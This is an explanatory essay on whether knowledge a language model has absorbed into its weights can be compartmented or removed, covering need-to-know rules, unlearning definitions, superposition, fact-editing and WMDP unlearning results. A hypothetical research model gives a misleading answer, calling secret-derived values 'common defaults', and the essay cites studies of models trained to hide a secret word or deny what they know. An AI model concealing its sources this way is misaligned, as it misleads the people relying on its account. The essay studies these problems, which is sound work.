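# Whether Knowledge Absorbed into Model Weights Can Be Compartmented

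## What would it mean to compartment knowledge inside a model?

Compartmentation means dividing secret information into compartments and opening each one only to people whose work requires it. Armies, intelligence services and companies use it to limit what any one person can betray or let slip. An artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory can apply it to its staff, but it is much less clear whether the laboratory can apply it to a model that has learned its secrets, because the model brings what it has learned to every task.

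Compartments are based on the principle of "need to know". *Need To Know*, a glossary entry from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, defines this as a rule that individuals, processes and systems get only the information necessary for their authorised functions, so it already covers software. A security clearance does not satisfy the rule by itself. It makes someone eligible to see classified information, but particular bodies of that information need separate permission, as ClearanceJobs, a US recruitment site for cleared workers, explains. Two officers with the same clearance may therefore have no right to read each other's files. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes compartments as nonhierarchical because they control access more finely than levels of secrecy do.

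*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, makes compartments the central principle for protecting AI methods. In its example, a laboratory has a secret training recipe, and Dr. Chen, who selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Under a need-to-know rule, the recipe's team sends her a summary that answers her question but omits the recipe. Stricter levels add logged transfers and separate encryption keys. At the strictest level, the two teams work in separate facilities, nobody belongs to both compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them first waits out a cooling-off period.

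Nearly all of these measures work by keeping the recipe from reaching Dr. Chen. Only the restrictions on staff who change compartments address what a person already knows, and they restrict the person without removing the knowledge. A model trained on the recipe is like someone who has already read it.

### Insights, weights and an invented rule

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sort these insights by the stage at which they apply. Some apply during a model's main training, such as a network design or a way of cleaning data. Others improve the model after that training, for instance by adjusting it to human ratings of its answers. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it. The definition excludes raw data, methods that are already public, and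 the models themselves.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what it does. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a passage of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a single weight *w* the basic step is

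*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to *w*, and *η*, the learning rate, fixes the size of the shift. If *η* is too large, the weights overshoot and the error can grow. If it is too small, the run spends compute (processor time) on steps that achieve little. Engineers usually vary *η* in the course of a run.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Both methods change a model's weights through the same kind of update.

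Suppose a laboratory discovers a rule for setting the learning rate, a short formula that calculates *η* for the next stage of a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text left. With it, the laboratory can train an equally good model using a tenth less compute. The rule is invented, but the size of the saving is realistic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a saving of a tenth equals about five weeks of the field's progress.

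The same study lists four properties that decide how hard an insight is to protect, and the rule does badly on most of them:

- Size: the formula fits on one line, so one person can memorise it.
- Access: everyone who launches a training run needs the rule, or at least the values it gives.
- Medium: it sits in code, configuration files, notes and several people's heads.
- Observability: here the laboratory is better off, since a subtle training trick may leave no obvious sign that outsiders could detect.

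What a thief would gain also depends on how well the insight transfers to other systems and how long it stays valuable before someone else finds or surpasses it. The authors see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

### How the rule can reach a research model

Suppose also that the laboratory uses a language model to help with its research. The prompt is the text the model receives for a particular task. An engineer can put the rule in the prompt, or a search tool can add a document that contains it. Neither changes the model's weights, so the model can use the rule only while it remains in the prompt.

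In *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) worked out what this difference means for access control, using the example of a writing assistant in an organisation where each document has its own list of permitted readers. If developers fine-tune one model on all the documents, only people with access to all of them can safely use it. Developers could instead train a model for each group of users, but *n* users form up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so ten users could require 1,023 models. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues favour a model trained on public data, with a search tool that retrieves only documents open to everyone in the session. When someone loses access to a document, the change takes effect without retraining.

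One experiment compared retrieval with fine-tuning by having GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, predict the abstracts of journal articles. Given the first tenth of each abstract, the public model had a perplexity of 10.9, where lower is better. A version fine-tuned on all the articles scored 10.6, and the public model scored 9.71 when it could search other articles by the same authors. Retrieval therefore did not reduce quality here. But the task favors retrieval, because authors' earlier articles resemble their next one. There may be no document to retrieve for a skill that the model would otherwise have learned by practice.

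Withdrawal also depends on what happens to the outputs. In Wutschitz and colleagues' scheme, an output inherits the restrictions of every document that contributed to it. A transcript in which the model applied the rule would be secret too, and a laboratory that later trained on such transcripts would move the rule from the prompt into the weights.

Knowledge enters the weights more directly through training text, such as a memo, a code comment, or a year of configuration files. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that a model is unlike a database. A clerk can find and delete a database record, but nobody can cleanly identify the part of the weights that came from one document. A laboratory can instead delete the document from the training data and train a new model, at great expense.

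A model can learn the rule from rewards, even if no document states it. Suppose the laboratory has the model set up small training runs and rewards attempts that reach a target with little compute. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model may learn to pick the learning rates that the formula would give, although the formula appears nowhere in its data. Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on discrete pieces of training data and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned across many of them.

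Finally, the laboratory may use the rule to build the research model but never give the model any text or task that involves the rule. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* is the data, and *A*(*D*) is the resulting weights, then the rule is part of *A*, and deleting data from *D* does not remove it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so this route may still carry risk.

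### Four tests of compartmentation

People who say that a model "keeps knowledge separate" may mean any of four things:

1. Silence: the model does not state the insight.
2. Removal: the laboratory can take the insight out and leave the rest of the model's abilities intact.
3. Influence: the model's outputs outside the compartment are the same as if it had never learned the insight.
4. Rediscovery: the model cannot work the insight out again.

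Removal suits a laboratory that wants the insight gone from the model. If it wants only one team to use the insight, it needs the influence test, which allows the insight to stay in the system as long as it does not affect the model that people without access get.

Research on removing knowledge from a model is called machine unlearning. It aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In the notation of *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), the forget set *D*f is the data whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set *D*r is everything else. Exact unlearning produces the filtered model, *A*(*D*r), which is the model that the same training procedure yields when run from the start on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights to try to approximate the filtered model. Researchers settle for this because retraining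 takes so much compute. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but computationally prohibitive for modern language models.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The comparison is therefore between distributions of models. One common version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out, requires for every set *R* of possible models that

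Pr[unlearned model in *R*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[filtered model in *R*] + *δ*

and the same with the two models exchanged. When *ε* and *δ* are both zero, the distributions are identical. Larger values can allow a great deal. Differential privacy, a method of protecting individuals' data, rests on an inequality of the same form, and Wutschitz and colleagues report that values of *ε* up to 10 have stopped concrete attacks in practice. The factor *e*^10 is about 22,000. "Approximately unlearned" means little until someone gives the numbers.

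"The rest intact" has no fixed meaning without the filtered model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that data can give a model a derived capability, one that extends beyond the examples in the data. Their example is a model that gets better at mathematics by training on solutions its developers had no right to use. If the developers must undo that training, they must also remove the improvement, except for whatever part a filtered model would have had anyway. The same applies to the learning-rate rule. Say that the research model configures 60 training runs out of 100 well, and a filtered model manages 50. A removal method that leaves the score at 60 has left some of the rule's influence behind, and one that lowers it to 30 has destroyed abilities the model learned from other data. Someone who compared the result only with the original model would count the fall from 60 to 50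 as damage.

The comparison is useful only if the forget set is well chosen. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which undoes the effect of particular examples, from a stricter "unlearning", which removes a whole concept and so requires a comparison with a model that never saw any instance of it. If the laboratory filters out the memo that announces the rule but keeps a year of configuration files that follow it, the filtered model can learn the rule from the files. If it filters out everything about learning rates, the model will be poor at configuring any run. Bogen and colleagues consider this boundary hard to draw without being arbitrary. The usual definition varies the data and holds the procedure *A* fixed, so it doesn't help with the rule as part of the recipe. The right comparison in that case would be with a model built by a different procedure.

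The influence test has a counterpart in computer security, where it goes by the name of non-interference. Wutschitz and colleagues adapt it to machine learning as follows. Let *D*(*U*) be the part of the data that a group of users *U* may see. If two data sets *D* and *D*′ agree on that part, then for every query *x* and every set *S* of outputs,

Pr[*f*(*x*, *D*, *U*) in *S*] = Pr[*f*(*x*, *D*′, *U*) in *S*]

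where *f* is the whole system, including its training. Now let *D*′ contain nothing except what the group may see. The right-hand side then describes a system trained without the secret data, which is to say a filtered model. People outside the compartment must get the answers that a filtered model would give, with the same probabilities. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) extends the requirement to the point at which the output ends, since even the length of an answer could carry information.

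The filtered model cannot serve as the standard for rediscovery, because it can fail that test itself. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a retrained model may answer questions from the forget set correctly by generalising from other data. A capable research model that has never seen the rule might derive it from published work on learning rates, or by running experiments. The laboratory's secret would then be out even though the model's weights contained nothing from the compartment.

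Testing for silence doesn't require a comparison model either, and silence is the easiest of the four to achieve. Suppose an engineer without access to the compartment asks the research model to configure a training run for a speech recogniser. The model writes a file that lowers the learning rate in stages, using exactly the values the compartmented formula gives. When the engineer asks where the values come from, the model replies that they are common defaults. Neither the file nor the reply states the formula, so the model passes on silence. It fails on influence because a filtered model would have chosen other values, and the run would have cost a ninth more.

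Researchers have built models that behave much like this. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that describes a secret word without ever stating it, although the word appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) presents one that tailors its replies to a female user but denies knowing the user's sex when asked. Both teams trained this behaviour on purpose, so their models show that knowledge can influence a model's replies without the model disclosing it, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

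Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is often enough when the only aim is to control what a model discloses. But the learning-rate rule is hard to keep secret even if the model never states it, because the engineer could recover the formula by fitting a curve to the learning rates in configuration files for a few models of different sizes.

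## How does a network store a fact, and how does it store a skill?

A laboratory that wants to remove the learning-rate rule from its research model has to change some weights and leave the rest alone. This would be easy if a few weights held only that rule, but networks seldom seem to work that way. The evidence also differs between facts, such as the wording of the formula, and skills, such as picking a good learning rate without looking anything up.

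### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model's network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations depend on the prompt. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation.

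A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more often the feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of values across many neurons. A later layer can compute how strongly the feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching value in the pattern and adding the results.

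*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reviews why features don't correspond to individual neurons. Individual neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons and their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

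This example uses a layer with two neurons and three features. Each reading below is for an input that contains only the feature in question, at strength 1.

| Feature | Direction | Normal reading | After deleting neuron 1 | After deleting direction A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: learning-rate rule | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B: railway timetables | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| C: chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

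Suppose an engineer deletes neuron 1 because it responds most strongly to the rule. The activations for A change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), and the reading falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The deletion leaves about a third of the rule in place, but it also removes about a third of railway timetables and all of chess.

Deleting the direction, by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along A, is more precise. This leaves railway timetables intact, because B is at right angles to A. If the layer held only these two features, the engineer would have succeeded. But chess overlaps with the rule by 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the subtraction takes 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) away from (1, 0). The result is (0.36, −0.48), which means the chess reading falls from 1 to 0.36. With only two neurons, no third direction can be at right angles to both of the others.

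Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so a typical overlap is much smaller than 0.8. But the engineer in the example knew all the directions in advance, while in a real model someone has to find them.

### Looking for the place where a fact sits

Early work on this question was optimistic. ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods from 2022, treat the weights in some of a model's early and middle layers as a store of associations. The subject of a sentence, such as Paris, is the key, and the store returns what goes with it, such as France. An edit changes the weights so that the same key returns something else.

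The developers of these methods used causal tracing, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes, to help choose which layers to edit. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the activations. A second run adds random noise to the subject, which lowers the probability of "Seattle" in this example from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but copies in the saved activations at one group of layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

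Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing where a fact is stored helps with editing it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that is now several generations old, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits worked. ROME achieved 99% of the possible change in the model's answer at layer 6, where it is usually applied, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

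The same held when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them. Across every kind of edit they tried, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. If that's right, an edit can change the model's answer while the original information remains elsewhere in the network. They caution that they studied short factual sentences and fairly small models.

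Nobody knew where the facts really were in these experiments, so two methods of finding a fact could agree and both be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They continued the training of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all the weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not reliably memorise the details.

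The team then used three existing unlearning methods to remove half of the groups, and looked at which weights changed. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both try to find the relevant components first, scored 0.500. SimNPO, which trains against the forget set, scored 0.515. A comparison method given the true location scored 0.915. Scores for the larger model were almost identical.

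Judged by its outputs, SimNPO did reasonably well. Only 17.7% of the tokens (word fragments) in the smaller model's answers still matched the forgotten addresses. The informed method reduced this to 1.6% with a much cruder training objective. In the larger model, the methods differed in how much they damaged other knowledge. SimNPO lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 28.8 points, while the informed method lowered it by 1.5. Knowing the location also made email addresses harder to recover through later fine-tuning, although SimNPO held up equally well for phone and licence numbers.

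LACUNA shows that these methods miss the location of a fact stored in specific weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary training stores facts that way. Boglioni and colleagues assigned their facts to individual weights at random, which training is unlikely to do, and they concede that storage in standard models may not be very local. They suggest confining sensitive material to chosen weights during training, which a laboratory would have to plan before training begins.

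*CLUE* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that identifying neurons tied to the forget set, along with "conflict" neurons, helped unlearning whether the method changed 10% or 90% of the parameters. Its measures include accuracy and text overlap on the forget set, which can improve even if the method hasn't found where the knowledge is stored, as SimNPO's results show.

### Which documents does a skill come from?

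A fact usually appears in the training data as an identifiable sentence, but a skill may not. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two by tracing models' answers back to training documents. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain, while the reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

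For each question they ranked 5 million training documents by influence. The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which nobody can afford to do 5 million times. They estimated it instead with a formula from statistics:

influence of *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here ∇*L*(*x*) lists the slopes of the error on document *x* with respect to all the weights, and ∇*f* lists the slopes of a measure of how probable the model makes its answer. *H* describes how the slopes of the overall error change as the weights move. Roughly, a document scores high if a little more training on it would make the answer more likely.

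For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained steps of the solution but ranked too low to make the top 500.

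The documents that ranked high for reasoning often demonstrated a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas the influential documents were different for most factual questions.

The results only partly support the idea that facts come from a few documents and skills from many. A single document usually influenced a reasoning answer less than a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the total influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they allow that the pattern could be noise. They sampled only part of the training data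 and left out fine-tuning.

This makes the forget set for the learning-rate rule even harder to choose. When the model sets a learning rate, it may draw on tutorials and published scripts unrelated to the secret, as well as on the laboratory's own files.

### Do skills occupy their own neurons?

A skill could come from many documents and still end up in one compact part of the network. Michaud and colleagues tested this with small networks and an artificial task. The network receives a string of zeros and ones and has to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Digits at the start of the string specify which positions count. A basic subtask uses three positions, and a composite subtask combines three basic ones.

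Researchers trained networks on two families of subtasks that had no positions in common, then tried to keep one family and remove the other. They deleted as many neurons as they could while brief retraining still restored the first family's composite subtask, starting with the neurons that mattered least to it. Often the network could then regain part of the other family's composite subtask too. The two skills were unrelated but shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied with the random starting point of training, and in some networks the deletion did separate the skills.

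Michaud and colleagues also improved the separation by training the network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards the unwanted skill was gone, and retraining did not bring it back at any level of deletion. This suggests that, at least in a toy network, the overlap was partly accidental and could be undone with further training.

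Another experiment examined the order in which skills develop, using a composite subtask that combined four basic ones and covered 16 positions. When the training data included the basic subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within 2 billion examples. When the data contained only the composite subtask, none of the 40 did, probably because networks learn the basic skills first and then build on them. If the laboratory's rule likewise builds on a general understanding of how training runs behave, the laboratory cannot remove that understanding without damaging the rule, and a model that keeps the understanding has much of what it needs to relearn the rule. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't claim that the effect is as strong in real tasks.

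They also tried to reduce a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to only its ability to predict Python code. They deleted the components that seemed least relevant to Python and then retrained the model on Python. Deleting components at random worked about as well. They could not find a set of "Python neurons" with their method of scoring relevance. Because the method was simple and they did not measure which other abilities the smaller models kept, the experiment provides little evidence about how well an unwanted skill could be removed.

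The underlying disagreement is about what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model might be a large collection of separate mechanisms for different kinds of tasks, in which case someone could in principle extract the ones they want. Or it might rely on one unified algorithm for every task, in which case a narrow model as good as the general one may be hard to make. Compartments inside a research model are much more plausible in the first case.

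### Does the way a model learns make a difference?

Two models can know the same facts but differ in how easily someone can remove those facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, changing only how the text presented the facts. They then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to increase the model's error on those facts. Their score compares how quickly the model lost these facts with how quickly it lost the ones it was supposed to keep. A score of 0.5 means it lost both at the same rate, and higher scores, up to a maximum of 1, mean the removal was more selective.

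| How the training text presented the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three paraphrases of facts to forget, one sentence for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| One sentence for facts to forget, three paraphrases of the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three paraphrases of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs mixing facts to forget and facts to keep | 0.50 | 0.47 |
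| Same kind of paragraphs, but forgetting everything about chosen people | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Repeating a fact in different words made it harder to remove, unless the facts to keep were also repeated in different words. Mixing facts to forget and facts to keep in one paragraph was worse, because gradient ascent then destroyed both at about the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity, even though the paragraph still covered the same person. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on mixed paragraphs ties all the facts to the person's name, so that they are strengthened or weakened together. The effect was not universal, since on a second data set, about invented authors, gradient ascent still scored 0.58 on mixed paragraphs with Llama2-7B.

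A year of configuration files closely resembles the mixed paragraphs, because each file sets the learning rate next to dozens of ordinary settings that the model should remember. A laboratory that expected to remove the rule later could keep its descriptions of the rule in separate documents, but it could hardly run its experiments without writing the values into configuration files. The study also covers only facts learned in fine-tuning, and even its best results are far from 1.

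Other researchers want to separate knowledge from reasoning much earlier. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) starts a model's training on abstract, structured data to reduce what it calls "knowledge-reasoning entanglement", and reports that ordinary training on language, code and mathematics then goes better. An earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), looks for where such models hold the useful structure. Better training and modular structure are encouraging, but only a removal test can show whether secret knowledge could be removed more cleanly from these models.

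Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, found evidence that generalising better from its data does not make a model's knowledge harder to remove. Grokking is when a network memorises its training data, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise well. Liang and Li saved image classifiers before and after this change and applied the same unlearning methods to both versions. They tried to make the classifiers forget 15% or 50% of the images from two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

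The later versions did better with every unlearning method. In one network, after SCRUB, accuracy on the 15% forget set was 25.07% for the early version and 3.70% for the grokked one. The grokked version also classified new images more accurately. Liang and Li attribute the difference to a more modular internal structure, in which the training steps that remove the forget set interfere less with everything else. They report the same tendency in a language model trained on question-and-answer data. Grokking took five to six times as much training, and they present it as a way to study separability, without recommending it as a practical method.

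The result is less favourable when compared with the filtered model. That model would still recognise many of the deleted images because it would have learned from the remaining ones in the same two classes, so its accuracy on them would probably be far above 3.70%. The experiment shows only that a well-generalised network can lose its performance on chosen examples with little damage elsewhere.

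These networks were also small, and Liang and Li removed examples rather than a skill. The laboratory needs to remove a skill. It would gain little from a model that had forgotten particular configuration files but still chose learning rates by the formula it had learned from them.

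## What else is lost when a body of knowledge is removed?

Even if the laboratory could list everything it wanted its research model to forget, it would still have to change weights that the model uses for other purposes, and some wanted abilities would probably suffer. The amount of loss depends on the removal method, the text the engineers use to protect everything else, and how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the rest of the network.

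### Two aims in one formula

Most removal methods fine-tune the model to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

The first term is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is small when the model still behaves as it used to on the retain set. The weight *α* sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If *α* is very large, the model hardly changes, and if it is zero, nothing protects the model's other abilities. Methods differ mainly in how they define the two terms.

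The simplest choice is gradient ascent, the usual training step in reverse. The loss on a text is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that really comes next. If *g*f is the slope of this loss on a sentence from the forget set, the step is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *η* × *g*f

The program repeats this until the model no longer produces the sentence. The trouble is that the process has no natural end. In ordinary training, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it fades as the model gets the token right. At *p* = 0.99 it is only 0.01. In gradient ascent the push is strongest when the model already gets the token wrong, and −log *p* has no upper limit. The program therefore keeps changing weights long after the sentence has gone. Engineers usually add the retain term to hold it back, which changes the step to

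*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *η* × (*g*f − *α* × *g*r)

where *g*r is the slope of the ordinary loss on retain text.

In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) made Mistral-7B, a small open model, forget one real person at a time by applying plain gradient ascent to Wikipedia text about that person. The model stopped giving any correct answers about the target, but it also lost most of its knowledge of other people. On questions about them that it had answered correctly before, it now named the right person 9.3% of the time and gave the right detail about a person 12.4% of the time. Its average on seven general tests fell from 62.2% to 45.0%.

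Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. It goes as follows:

1. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer, and draws a random direction *u*.
2. The program runs forget text through the model and measures how far the activations at that layer are from *c* × *u*, where *c* sets the length of the target.
3. It runs retain text through both copies and measures how far the model's activations have drifted from the frozen ones.
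4. It adds the two measurements, adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it, and starts again with new text.

If *h* is the activations of the model under change and *h*₀ those of the frozen copy, the loss is

*L* = ‖*h*(*x*f) − *c* *u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*x*r) − *h*₀(*x*r)‖²

After enough steps, text about the unwanted subject produces noise at the chosen layer that later layers can make little use of. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite target, so it changes the activations less as they approach that target.

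### Reading a trade-off curve

Engineers can run any of these methods gently or harshly, so a single result is weak evidence about a method or a model. Researchers try several settings and plot the rise in the forget loss against the rise in the retain loss. In an example with invented numbers, the laboratory wants to remove the learning-rate rule. The research model's loss on the forget set is 2.0, while a filtered model's would be 2.4, so the target is a rise of 0.4. That would leave the right next token with about two thirds of its former probability, since *e*^−0.4 is about 0.67.

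| Setting | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Setting 3 can be discarded because setting 2 produces as much forgetting with a smaller increase in retain loss. The other four settings form the retain–forget trade-off curve, which gives the smallest known increase in retain loss for each amount of forgetting. The curve gets steeper, since going from 0.10 to 0.25 on forgetting adds 0.03 to the retain loss, while going from 0.25 to 0.40 adds 0.08. The laboratory should choose setting 4. Setting 5 pushes the forget loss past the filtered model's, so it is breaking the model instead of removing the rule.

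Suppose a second model's forget loss rises by 0.40 while its retain loss rises by only 0.03, a quarter of the first model's rise for the same rise in forget loss. But 0.03 is an average. If the retain set covers 100 subjects equally, the loss may have risen by 0.03 in each, which hardly anyone would notice, or by 3.0 in one subject and not at all in the other 99. In that one subject, the right token would keep only a twentieth of its former probability.

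### Removing dangerous knowledge in 2024

The best-known removal experiment caused roughly this kind of uneven damage. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to the dangerous material but not part of it, such as published methods for reconstructing viruses. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

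An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions and a removal method called CUT, while the published version has 3,668 questions and a method called RMU. The methods differ mainly in the direction in which they push the model's activations on forget text. RMU draws this direction at random, whereas CUT finds it by comparing the model's activations for the prompts "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", then pushes toward the novice. Both methods use the same retain term.

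The biology forget set consisted of the research papers the questions were based on. The cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that matched terms such as "firewall bypass". Li and colleagues also collected retain sets on harmless biology and computing, but they got better results with general Wikipedia text. They explain that a retain set close to the forget set can teach the model the unwanted knowledge again.

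These are CUT's results on two open models of the time, in percent. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and the last four rows are individual subjects from it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | after | Yi-34B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
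| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

CUT hardly changed Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score, but it lowered the model's virology score to the level of guessing. If all 57 subjects counted equally, the 29.5-point fall in virology would lower the average by only about half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT removed too much, including introductory virology. A model trained on data without the targeted material would probably know less virology too, but nobody trained one, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall goes beyond what filtering the data would have caused.

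CUT was much more precise than competing methods. After LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on retain text, Zephyr-7B still answered 59.5% of the dangerous biology questions correctly, yet its MMLU score fell to 45.2%. It also scored 1.00 on a conversation test, the lowest possible mark.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove whole school and university subjects. When CUT reduced accuracy on physics from 38.8% to 22.2%, accuracy on closely related mathematics questions fell by about one point. Removing law did much more damage to other knowledge. Accuracy on the two targeted law subjects fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which CUT was meant to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 32.4%, and overall MMLU accuracy dropped by almost eight points. The team had picked these subjects because they seemed fairly separate from the rest of the test, so how separate a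 subject seems to a human reader is a poor guide to how much damage removing it will do.

They did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. For knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers, they suggest giving ordinary users a model with the knowledge removed and approved users the original. A laboratory could do the same with its secrets, but it would have to keep the two models apart and still accept the damage in one of them.

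### Damage that averages miss

MMLU's fixed questions can reveal damage only in the subjects they cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage elsewhere. They counted a question as a "knowledge hole" if it was sensible, the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answered it badly, and the forget set did not contain the answer. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible reply.

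For the first set of questions, the team took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If the forget set explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. They tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. Unlearning had lowered its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.4% and barely changed its score on a test of school science. Yet 45.7% of its answers to the 105 keyword questions got the lowest grade, compared with none of the original model's answers. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine.

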